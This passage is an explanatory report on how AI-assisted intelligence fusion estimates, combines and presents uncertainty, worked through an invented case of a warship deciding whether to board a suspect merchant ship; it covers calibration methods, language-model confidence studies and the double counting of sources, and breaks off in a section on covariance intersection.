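# Uncertainty in AI-Assisted Intelligence Fusion: How It Is Estimated, Passed On and Shown to Decision-Makers

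## From sensor reports to a recommendation

Intelligence fusion combines reports from several sources into one estimate of what is there and what is going on. Pernin, Moore and Comanor (2007), in *The Knowledge Matrix Approach to Intelligence Fusion*, expected it to largely determine whether US forces make good use of the intelligence they collect. Before computers, staff officers did this work by hand, for example by comparing an aerial photograph with an intercepted message and an informant's account, then writing down a judgement. Software now does a growing part of the job. The US company Palantir sells MetaConstellation, a platform that takes in data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform's vision models pick out vehicles and structures in the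 images, while language software searches the text for hostile actors and their intentions. Palantir says the platform can also alert a person when the data meet a rule the user has set.

Each of these steps leaves some uncertainty. Haze can blur an image, an informant can lie, and two reports that seem to confirm each other can come from the same person. A system can pass this uncertainty on to the decision-maker, or drop it along the way and present an unqualified answer. Evidence is needed to determine whether passing it on improves decisions, as one might expect, or only makes people more confident in them.

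### A ship that may carry prohibited cargo

In an invented example, a naval watch, the team on duty in a warship's operations room, must decide whether to board a merchant ship that may carry prohibited cargo. Of the ships on this route, 5% carry such cargo. This is the base rate, the chance the watch would give before it knew anything specific about this ship.

An image model then examines drone pictures and flags the ship. The model flags 80% of the ships that carry the cargo (its hit rate) and 10% of those that do not (its false-alarm rate). A second model, which reads shipping records such as port calls and ownership papers, also flags the ship. Its hit rate is 60% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. A human source in the last port reports that the cargo is aboard. Nobody has separate hit and false-alarm rates for this source, but the officer who runs the source judges that such a report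 is four times as likely if the cargo is aboard as if it is not.

The 80% is the share of cargo-carrying ships that the model flags. It is easily mistaken for the chance that a flagged ship carries the cargo, which also depends on the base rate and on the share of innocent ships that the model flags.

Locher and Costa use a similar case in *Ontological Considerations for Uncertainty Propagation in High Level Information Fusion* (2013). Analysts have good evidence that a terrorist group will smuggle a radiological bomb into the United States on a freighter, and must work out which freighter. Locher and Costa rank this among the simpler problems because the analysts already know what kind of situation they face. By contrast, when activity rises at a country's military bases, analysts may not know whether it is an exercise, a crackdown at home, a coup or the start of a war.

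### Perception, fusion and recommendation

The perception layer contains the models that turn raw data (images, signals, text) into detections and labels, each with a score. For the ship, the image model labels the drone's pictures "prohibited cargo" with a score of, say, 0.83. That score looks like a probability but may not be one. The ship may be of a type that was not in the training data, or its crew may be trying to fool the model. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece, Cerutti and colleagues, 2019) lists the conditions that military systems have to cope with: situations that change fast, little real data for training, inputs that are noisy, incomplete or wrong, and adversaries who use deception to defeat algorithms. Information is also lost if the system applies a cut-off. If it flags everything above 0.5, later steps cannot distinguish a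 ship that scored 0.51 from one that scored 0.99.

The fusion layer combines detections and reports into one estimate of what is there. It first has to establish that the ship in the drone's pictures is the ship in the records, which is harder when a crew broadcasts a false name. It then has to weigh the evidence without double counting, which means treating reports that share an origin as independent. Suppose the human source also tipped off a port authority last month, which added a note to the shipping record. The shipping-record model may then flag the ship because of the tip, so the watch counts the same person's claim twice.

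Fusion also relies on rules that link one object to another, and these rules have exceptions. Locher and Costa give two radar examples. Older F-15 fighters carry the AN/APG-63 radar, so its signal points very strongly to an F-15, but fourteen US Customs and Border Protection aircraft carry it too. The Tin Shield radar often serves the SA-10 anti-aircraft missile system, but it can also work alone. A sample rule in their paper puts the chance of an SA-10 battery close to a Tin Shield radar at 95%. A planner can allow for the other 5% if the fusion layer keeps that figure, but not if it only draws an SA-10 battery on the map.

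The recommendation layer turns the fused estimate into a proposed action or a ranked list for a person. Because the estimate alone cannot determine the action, someone must weigh the harm of a needless boarding against the harm of missed cargo and set a decision threshold, the probability above which acting should do less harm, on average, than not acting. Whoever sets the threshold may weigh these harms in a way that nobody on the watch would accept. The screen may display the word "board" without showing how narrowly the estimate exceeded the threshold. The user may then accept the machine's output despite evidence against it, a failing known as automation bias, which Wood and colleagues count among the more common objections to decision support software.

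Some institutions deliberately keep the estimate separate from the recommendation. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, states that the agencies do not make policy recommendations. That rule covers policy, not running a warship, but the concern behind it applies to both. People who favour an action may start to shape the estimate to suit it. Software that handles every step from the camera to the ranked list combines the two jobs in one product.

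Engineers who build fusion systems divide the work somewhat differently. They use levels that take their name from the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US defence body that also gave the field a shared vocabulary in the Joint Directors of Laboratories' *Data Fusion Lexicon* (1991). Locher and Costa set out the revised version:

| JDL level | What the system estimates | Nearest layer |
|---|---|---|
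| 0 | Signals and features | Perception |
| 1 | Individual objects | Perception and fusion |
| 2 | Situations: how objects relate to one another | Fusion |
| 3 | Costs and benefits, including those of possible actions | Recommendation |
| 4 | The system's own performance | None; for the ship, this could mean sending the drone back for another look |

The levels fit only loosely, and engineers disagree about where level 1 ends, but the levels help to locate the hard part. According to Locher and Costa, engineers understand well how uncertainty passes through a system at the low levels, mostly thanks to work on radar tracking. At level 2 and above, they had many competing techniques in 2013 but no agreed way to compare them.

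### Kinds of doubt, and calibration

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model or analyst does not know. Sea spray can make a harmless deck load look exactly like a forbidden one. Even a perfect model would be unsure about that picture, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the model is unsure because its training pictures included no ships of this class, the uncertainty is epistemic, and more training pictures would reduce it. The distinction is useful because epistemic uncertainty is a reason to find out more before acting. It is not absolute, though, because another drone pass in clear air would remove uncertainty that counted as randomness in the first picture.

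Sherman Kent, who worked on the US government's national estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, drew a similar distinction in different terms in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). He describes a briefing on a reconnaissance flight. The existence of a new airfield is close to plain fact. The statement that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield is a judgement about something knowable, and the evidence goes perhaps 90% of the way to establishing it. Whether the other country will lengthen the runways may be something no one can know, because its leaders may not have decided.

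Calibration is the match between stated probability and observed frequency. If a system is well calibrated, about 70% of the ships it gives a 70% chance of carrying the cargo will turn out to carry it. If only 40% do, the system is overconfident at that level. Testing calibration requires many cases with known outcomes, and a navy learns the outcome mainly for the ships it boards. Good calibration alone doesn't make a system useful, since one that gave every ship on this route a 5% chance would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the navy choose which ship to board. Engineers can bring a model's scores closer to observed frequencies, but a model that is well calibrated in one sea may not be in another.

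### Likelihood and analytic confidence in official standards

When intelligence services make a judgement, they state separately how probable the event is (likelihood) and how sound the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate are (analytic confidence). One watch might put the chance of prohibited cargo at 60% on the strength of several tested sources, and another might reach the same figure from a rumour and a hunch. The second watch has much better reason to wait for another report. *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence* (Isaksen and McNaught, 2019) treats likelihood, analytic confidence and the grading of sources as the core of the analyst's craft, and notes that analysts have no established method for estimating the probabilities.

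The concern with wording goes back at least to 1951, when a US estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc a "serious possibility". A senior State Department official asked Kent what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour, and the official was taken aback, because he and his staff had read the phrase as much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence. Their figures ran from 20% to 80%. With one ally he drew up a table of five terms:

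- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

An earlier draft had eleven terms, and Kent dropped it because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", disliked the whole idea, and he gave up hope of getting everyone to adopt a fixed vocabulary.

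Britain and the United States each now have a fixed set of terms for expressing probability. Defence Intelligence, part of the UK Ministry of Defence, developed the British yardstick in the early 2000s. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who leads a profession that the Joint Intelligence Organisation puts at more than 1,700 analysts across government, now maintains it. PHIA's current guidance is *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets out the American terms. ODNI says the director reapproved the standards in June 2023. Technical amendments since 2015 deal with annual training and the office that hears analysts' complaints, and keep the principle of a fixed set of terms.

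| UK Probability Yardstick | Range | US ICD 203 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
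| Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

These differences start to matter when software produces the numbers. A 42% chance is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale and "unlikely" on the American one. The British scale has gaps between its ranges, so no term covers a computed 52%. Adjacent American ranges share endpoints, so the ship's base rate of 5% falls under two terms. PHIA prefers words to figures because most intelligence judgements are not based on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. That argument is weaker for a fusion layer, which does compute a figure, but the figure is only as reliable as the hit rates and base rates used to compute it.

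Analysts using PHIA's scale rate analytic confidence as high, moderate or low after assessing the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They also state where the remaining doubt comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. ODNI likewise asks analysts to explain their confidence, and forbids them to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

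That American rule followed years of confusion, which a paper from the US National Intelligence University, with information up to April 2019, traces to the 2007 edition of the directive. That edition required confidence levels without defining them, so agencies chose their own criteria and senior readers could not tell what the levels meant. The 2015 text separated statements of likelihood from statements of confidence, but the confusion continued, partly because the two are distinct but not independent. An analyst cannot sensibly write that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and also claim low confidence in that judgement, since weak evidence cannot support near certainty.

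These judgements rest on grades for the raw reports. NATO's scheme gives each source a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if nobody can judge its reliability. In the 2003 wording that Dragos posted for a working group on uncertainty, a B source has been right in the past but still leaves some doubt. The scheme also grades the information itself from 1 to 6. When Kent wrote, 1 meant that other independent or reliable sources had confirmed the information, 3 meant it was "possibly true" and 6 meant that nobody could judge it. Analysts do not always interpret these grades the same way.

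Although this kind of grading suits human informants best, the College of Policing already applies its own version to non-human sources such as closed-circuit television. A navy could grade an image model in the same way, but the watch would learn much less from a single letter than from the model's hit and false-alarm rates.

All these standards assume that a person writes the report. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Sustaining Decision Advantage* argues that the American standards suit a world of scarce secrets and long written documents. It points out that by 2023 the US agency for satellite imagery and mapping was taking in 70,000 data points a second. No analyst can write a confidence statement for each of those, so software has to pass on the uncertainty about them if it is to reach anyone.

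### Constrained recommendations and preserved uncertainty

A constrained recommendation offers only permitted options and takes effect only after a person approves it. The watch's software might recommend boarding the ship, following it, asking for another drone pass or letting it go. These limits restrict the software, but they give the person no grounds for refusing a recommendation unless the person also knows how strong the case for it is.

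Preserved uncertainty is uncertainty that passes from layer to layer and on to the person, instead of disappearing at a cut-off. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term. Engineers use the term "uncertainty propagation", usually to mean calculating how uncertainty in a system's inputs affects its outputs. Preserved uncertainty also includes conveying that uncertainty to the person who reads the output. The watch's screen might show a probability next to the word "board", the weight given to each source, and a warning that two of the sources may share an origin.

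Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the fuller screen helps. Technical tests of models and fusion methods can establish whether the numbers are reliable, but not how people will use them. Experiments that show uncertainty to some people and withhold it from others can isolate the effect of the display. If they measure accuracy and confidence separately, they can also detect reassurance, which is a rise in an operator's confidence or reliance without a rise in accuracy. Many such experiments use members of the public, who have little training and little at stake. Experiments on military identification are closer to the watch's task, but mistakes in a simulation have no real consequences. Interviews and surveys of analysts and senior officials show how professionals interpret uncertainty and what they want from it, which may differ from what would improve their decisions. Records of accidents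 and of systems in use show what people did under real pressure, but seldom what the same crew would have done with a different screen.

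## How perception models express confidence

The image model in the example gave the ship a score of 0.83 for "prohibited cargo". A classifier produces such a score in two steps. It first computes a raw output, or logit, for each label it can choose. A larger logit means that the picture fits the label better. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive scores that add up to 1:

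score for label k = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit for label k, and the sum runs over all the labels. If the ship's pictures produce logits of 2.0 for "prohibited cargo" and 0.4 for "no prohibited cargo", the exponentials are 7.39 and 1.49, which sum to 8.88. The score for "prohibited cargo" is then 7.39 / 8.88, or 0.83.

This calculation does not compare the score with how often the model is right. The scores also add up to 1 for any picture, including one that fits none of the labels. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, demonstrated the problem with a network that reads handwritten digits. As they rotated an image of a 1, the network labelled it a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with high scores for both wrong answers.

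Training also tends to inflate the scores. The usual training loss falls whenever the correct label gets a higher score, so a large network that already labels nearly all its training pictures correctly can reduce the loss further just by becoming more confident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) offers this explanation for its finding that larger networks were more accurate but worse calibrated, though it does not claim to prove it.

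### Measuring and correcting calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. Engineers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

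Brier score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both measures. Suppose a model labels ten pictures. It gives five labels a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.6, and two are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, which average to an ECE of 0.15. The squared differences between each label's confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) add up to 2.25, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.225.

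A second model also gets six of the ten labels right, but gives every label a confidence of 0.6. Its ECE is zero, although its scores are useless for telling right labels from wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the first model's. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the confidence scores separate right labels from wrong ones. It is also a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Some papers compute it over every possible label instead of only the chosen one, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

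Temperature scaling is the simplest common correction. It divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax:

adjusted score for label k = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Engineers choose T using labelled cases kept out of training. A temperature above 1 pulls the scores closer together. With T = 2, the ship's 0.83 becomes 0.69. The label with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

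When Guo and colleagues tested the method in 2017, most of their uncorrected networks had an ECE between 4% and 10%. For one network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, with many more numbers to fit, raised the ECE to 25.5% because it fitted the held-out cases too closely. These results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of how well networks are calibrated, but engineers still use temperature scaling, which relies on future pictures resembling the ones used to choose T.

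### The same flag at two base rates

That assumption can fail even if the pictures look the same as before. Suppose engineers tested the image model, with its hit rate of 80% and false-alarm rate of 10%, on 1,000 ships, half of which carried the cargo. It flagged 400 of the 500 ships with the cargo and 50 of the 500 without it, so 400 of its 450 flags (89%) were correct.

On the watch's route, only 5% of ships carry the cargo. Among 1,000 of those ships, the model flags 40 of the 50 carriers and 95 of the 950 others, so 40 of its 135 flags are right, or about 30%. The model recognises the cargo as well as before, but there are many more ships without it to flag by mistake.

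A score that was well calibrated on the test set needs the same correction. The odds of cargo were 1 to 1 in the test set and are 1 to 19 on the route, so the correction divides the odds behind each score by 19. A score of 0.90, which means odds of 9 to 1, falls to 0.32. Temperature scaling with T fitted on the test set cannot make this correction, because it scales the difference between the logits, whereas a change of base rate shifts that difference by a fixed amount.

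The correction depends on the accuracy of the base rate. If the true base rate were 2%, a flag would mean a 14% chance of cargo, and at 10% it would mean a 47% chance. Cassenti and Kaplan (2021), in *Robust uncertainty representation in human-AI collaboration*, point out that the base rate matters less as evidence about the particular case accumulates, but a single flag is not much evidence. The fusion layer must still combine it with the watch's two other reports on the ship.

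Real collections of ship images differ just as much. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) used two public sets of radar images and kept only the cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. Tankers made up 30% of one set and 2% of the other. A navy cannot infer from either share how common tankers are in the waters it patrols.

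### Deep ensembles

A single score cannot distinguish an ambiguous picture from an unfamiliar one. Deep ensembles address this by training several networks for the same task and comparing their answers. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five networks. Each starts from different random settings and sees the training data in a different order. For a new picture, the system averages the five sets of scores.

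Suppose five networks give the ship scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30 for cargo, an average of 0.68. Their wide disagreement suggests that the training data was not enough to determine how to read such a picture, which is epistemic uncertainty. If all five had given 0.68, the average would be the same, but their agreement would suggest that the picture itself is ambiguous, which is aleatoric uncertainty. If a system passes on only the average, the recipient cannot tell these two cases apart.

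This method takes about five times as much computing, both in training and for every picture, although the networks can run in parallel. A drone may not have that much computing power on board. Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computing, runs one network several times while randomly switching off parts of it, and measures how much the answers vary. Neither method guarantees accurate probabilities.

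### Evidential networks

An evidential network tries to get similar information from one network in one pass. Sensoy and colleagues, who included a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, replaced the softmax step with one that outputs an amount of evidence, eₖ, for each label. Evidence can be zero but not negative. With K labels, the calculation is:

- total strength: S = Σₖ (eₖ + 1)
- belief in label k: bₖ = eₖ / S
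- uncertainty: u = K / S
- estimated probability of label k: (eₖ + 1) / S

The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1. Suppose the network outputs 6 units of evidence for cargo and 2 against. Then S is 10, the probability of cargo is 70% and the uncertainty is 0.2. With 69 units for and 29 against, the probability is still 70%, but the uncertainty is only 0.02. With no evidence at all, the probability is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. *probly* (2026), a software package for uncertainty estimation, treats this uncertainty, u, as the epistemic part and calls it "vacuity".

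Training penalizes the network for assigning evidence to wrong labels. In the rotated-digit experiment, the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees of rotation, while the ordinary network's confidence stayed high.

Evidential deep learning is fast, but the meaning of its uncertainty is disputed. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as a model learns from more data. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, trained evidential networks on samples of different sizes and found that this uncertainty stayed almost constant, even though accuracy improved. They proved that this happens because, in a large family of these methods, a setting λ that the engineer picks before training fixes the evidence the network should report on familiar inputs at 1/λ. In a task with two labels, λ = 0.1 leads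 to an uncertainty of about 17%, and λ = 0.01 to about 2%, however many pictures the network has seen.

Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential networks work better as detectors of unfamiliar inputs than as measures of uncertainty. They instead train several models on different parts of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of the models' answers. This performed better in their tests but gave up much of the saving in computation. A high u may be a useful warning for the watch, but it would be unwise to read a u of 0.02 as a 2% probability.

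### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s, does offer a guarantee. Instead of one label with a score, it outputs a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, which works with any trained classifier:

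1. Engineers set aside labelled cases that the model has never seen, for example 500.
2. For each case they compute an error score: 1 minus the softmax score of the true label. A high error score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. They sort the error scores and find the cut-off q. For 500 cases and 90% coverage, q is the 451st smallest score.
4. For a new picture, the system outputs every label with a softmax score of at least 1 − q.

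Suppose q is 0.75, so a label needs a score of at least 0.25 to enter the set. For the ship, with scores of 0.83 and 0.17, the set contains only "prohibited cargo". A ship with scores of 0.60 and 0.40 gets both labels, which means the picture is not enough to choose between them.

The procedure needs hardly any extra computing, but it needs fresh labelled cases. Its guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a poor model produces large sets that rule out very little.

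The 90% is an average over all cases, not a guarantee for any particular kind of ship. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the average is taken over both the calibration data and the new case. On the watch's route, the sets could include the truth for 94% of innocent ships and only 14% of ships with the cargo, and the average would still be 90% because innocent ships are so common. A guarantee for each kind of picture would be more useful, but *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that no method can provide one without assumptions about the data, unless it always outputs every label. Engineers can get separate guarantees for a few broad groups, such as ships with and without the cargo, by setting a cut-off for each. This requires enough cases in each group, and a random sample of 500 ships from this route would include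 only about 25 with the cargo.

The guarantee also assumes that new data resemble the calibration data. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives the technical condition, exchangeability, as the basis of the standard result. Roughly, exchangeability means that the new case could have appeared anywhere among the calibration cases without looking out of place.

### Unfamiliar inputs, camouflage and drift

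All these methods learn what confidence should look like from past data, so they can fail when the data change. The best-known early test, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to standard test images at five strengths. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images, but its calibration error grew sharply as the distortion increased. Ensembles performed best under strong distortion, and most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Making a single network larger did not have the same effect. Most methods also produced confident answers when networks trained on handwritten digits were given images from an unrelated set.

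The 2026 ship study suggests that the problem remains for radar images. Awais and colleagues built classifiers on six large image models trained by other teams, then tested each classifier on ship images from the other set, which came from a different satellite. One classifier was right 64.5% of the time, but it called almost every vessel a cargo ship and recognised no tankers or fishing vessels.

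They also removed one type of ship from training to see whether the uncertainty scores would pick it out as unfamiliar. They measured this as the chance that a ship of the unknown type gets a higher uncertainty score than a ship of a known type, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. Even with the best of the six models in each case, the results varied widely:

| Uncertainty score | Result on unknown ship types |
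|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 49–52% |
| Softmax | 42–75% |
| Distance from the typical images of known types | 48–88% |

The dropout result may be partly due to the design, since only the small final part of each network used dropout. The distance measure did best overall, reaching 88% for tankers in one set, but it was no better than chance for tankers in the other. It was also poor at catching ordinary mistakes among known types. A navy could not assume that a warning that worked well on one set would also work at sea.

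Camouflage is harder still, because an opponent is trying to defeat the model. An adversarial example is an image with small changes, sometimes invisible to a person, that make a network mislabel it. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues included some in training, and Sensoy and colleagues found that evidential networks withstood them better than several alternatives on two benchmarks. Both studies digitally altered standard images, but a smuggler can put the cargo in ordinary containers. The picture then looks familiar, so five networks may agree on "no prohibited cargo", and an evidential network may report plenty of evidence for it. No method that examines only the picture can detect what it does not show. Conformal prediction also loses its guarantee, because the smuggler has chosen how the ship looks instead of leaving it to chance.

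Drift is a gradual change in the data, such as when new types of ship enter service, a camera ages, or smugglers move to another route and the base rate falls. Engineers can recalibrate the model with recent labelled cases, but most of those come from boardings, and the navy boards ships that already look suspicious. Recalibrating on those cases alone could make the model's confidence scores misleading for the rest of the traffic.

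### Confidence in language models

The model that reads shipping records may be a large language model, which can express confidence in several ways. As it writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the software asks for a plain yes or no, the probability of "yes" can serve as a score. This is also a softmax score, with the same weaknesses. In longer answers, token probabilities also depend on wording, so a true claim can get a low probability because it could be phrased in many ways. Many commercial services do not disclose these probabilities.

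The software can instead ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model and needs only one answer, but the number is generated text, and the wording of the request can affect it. A third method is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. If seven answers out of ten are "yes", the score is 70%. Ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one, and agreement shows only that the model is consistent. If a shipping record contains a forged port call, all ten answers may rely on it.

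Most recent tests examine stated confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. In one set, LifeEval, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years of the true age. On the hardest questions, which required a guess within one year, their average confidence was 34%, while the true chance, calculated from US life tables, was about 10%. But the models were underconfident on some easy sets, so lowering every stated figure would make their calibration there worse.

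ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. Random guessing with an honest 25% confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than honest guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, scored 0.367. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. With only one volunteer, the comparison with people means little, but the differences between models are large enough to matter to anyone choosing one.

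Even strong models can be very overconfident on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open mathematical conjectures for which it put its chance of success at 50% or more, and to give an estimate for each. It settled nine of the 87 that proved suitable for the test.

| Test | Average stated confidence | Average success |
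|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: 11 models, all question sets | 88% | 79% |
| LifeEval: 5 reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| LifeEval: 6 chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% |
| Khaitan and colleagues: 87 open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% |

The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were almost perfectly calibrated on LifeEval as a group. The conjectures were a much harder test. Because the model chose problems it rated as promising, the list probably contained many whose chances it had overestimated. Its estimates were still useful for ranking. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. Such scores could help a watch decide which shipping record to examine first, but comparing them with a decision threshold would be dangerous because the threshold depends on the actual probability. None of these tests used intelligence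 reports, which may be incomplete or deliberately false.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes in both images and text, so it could describe the drone's pictures and state its confidence in words. It can do well on calibration measures without basing its confidence on what is in the picture, for example by learning roughly how often it is right on each type of question.

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence changed when they replaced its written description of an image with a different one. Confidence hardly changed in about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, and in 82–90% for a version with extra training to improve its calibration. Confidence was higher when they blocked access to all of the model's written reasoning than when they blocked three-quarters of it. Confidence also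 did not consistently fall after the model wrote phrases such as "let me recheck".

A larger model with the same extra training had an ECE of only 8%, so the usual measure barely revealed the problem. These models are small, and the experiments with replaced descriptions used mathematical questions about images, so the results may not carry over to larger models or to pictures of ships. Yang and colleagues also cite work by Du and colleagues in which vision-language models' confidence barely changed when image quality got worse. Engineers can test for this before deploying a model at sea by adding haze to labelled pictures and checking whether confidence falls along with accuracy.

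## How fusion combines evidence and keeps or loses doubt

The watch starts from the base rate of 5% and has three pieces of evidence: the image model's flag, the shipping-record model's flag and the human source's report. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, is easiest to apply to odds. Odds compare the chance that the cargo is aboard with the chance that it is not, so 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio L:

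L = probability of the evidence if the cargo is aboard / probability of the evidence if it is not

odds after the evidence = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

"Likelihood" here has its statistical sense, the probability of the evidence given a claim, and not the sense it has in intelligence reports.

The image model flags 80% of ships with the cargo and 10% of those without it, so its flag has a ratio of 8. The record model's ratio is 60% divided by 10%, or 6, and the officer estimated the human source's ratio at 4. Together, the three ratios multiply the odds by 192. The odds become 192 to 19, which is a probability of 91%.

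The order of the evidence does not affect the result. The image flag alone raises the probability from 5% to 30%, the record flag raises it to 72%, and the human report raises it to 91%. If the officer later finds that the source invented the story, the watch can divide the odds by 4 and return to 72%, as long as the system stored the separate ratios, not just the final figure.

### Double counting

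Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the cargo is aboard and when it is not. The two models and the source will still tend to agree because all three respond to the same cargo, and that kind of agreement makes them useful. The calculation goes wrong when they agree for some other reason, such as a shared origin.

Suppose the navy had shown its drone pictures to officials in the last port, and the human source had only overheard one of them describing the pictures. The source's report then adds nothing to the image flag, so the report's ratio is 1 instead of 4. If an official also wrote a note in the shipping record, and the note triggered the record model, the record flag adds nothing either. In another case, the source may have real knowledge but also have caused the record flag, as with the earlier tip to the port authority.

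| How the sources are related | Combined ratio | Chance of cargo |
|---|---|---|
| All three are independent | 192 | 91% |
| The record flag comes from the source's tip | 32 | 63% |
| The source only repeats the imagery | 48 | 72% |
| The source and the record flag both repeat the imagery | 8 | 30% |

The watch's screen could show the same three confirmations in all four cases. No one could tell from the scores which case applied, so better calibration of each model would not help.

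Sources can also overlap in part, and the exact rule is then to compute each ratio given the evidence already counted. Suppose the source had overheard the officials but also seen some of the crates. Even after allowing for the pictures, the report might still be twice as probable with the cargo aboard as without it. The combined ratio would be 96, and the chance that the cargo is aboard would be 83%. Someone has to estimate that factor of two by judgment, because a navy will rarely have enough similar cases to measure it.

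Separate sensors are not always independent either. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes a commander looking for a hostage in one of several trucks. Three cameras pick up a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothing. She uses the case to illustrate how flexibly a language model could reason about such evidence, but it also shows why independence matters. If each sighting had a likelihood ratio of 3, three independent sightings would multiply the odds by 27. But all three cameras may have seen the same blue tarpaulin. The second and third pictures would then help confirm that something in the truck is blue, but not that it is clothing.

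### The same fault in tracking

Tracking systems combine estimates of position, each with a variance, which is the expected squared error if the estimate is right on average. Suppose two patrol vessels each estimate how far east the ship is, with a variance of 4 square kilometres, or a typical error of 2 km. If their errors are independent, the fused variance P follows from

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

This gives a variance of 2 and a typical error of about 1.4 km. But if both vessels took their estimate from the same radar plot, the real variance is still 4, and the system reports half of it.

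The mistake gets worse if the two vessels keep swapping their estimates and fusing them by this formula, because the stated variance halves each time. After five rounds it is 0.125, which implies a typical error of about 350 metres, although neither vessel has taken a new measurement. *Decentralized Data Fusion*, by Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues, uses the engineering term "data incest" for this and notes that keeping track of the shared information is often impossible.

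Covariance intersection is a method for fusing estimates whose overlap nobody knows. It gives the two estimates weights that add up to 1:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × [ω x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω) x₂/P₂]

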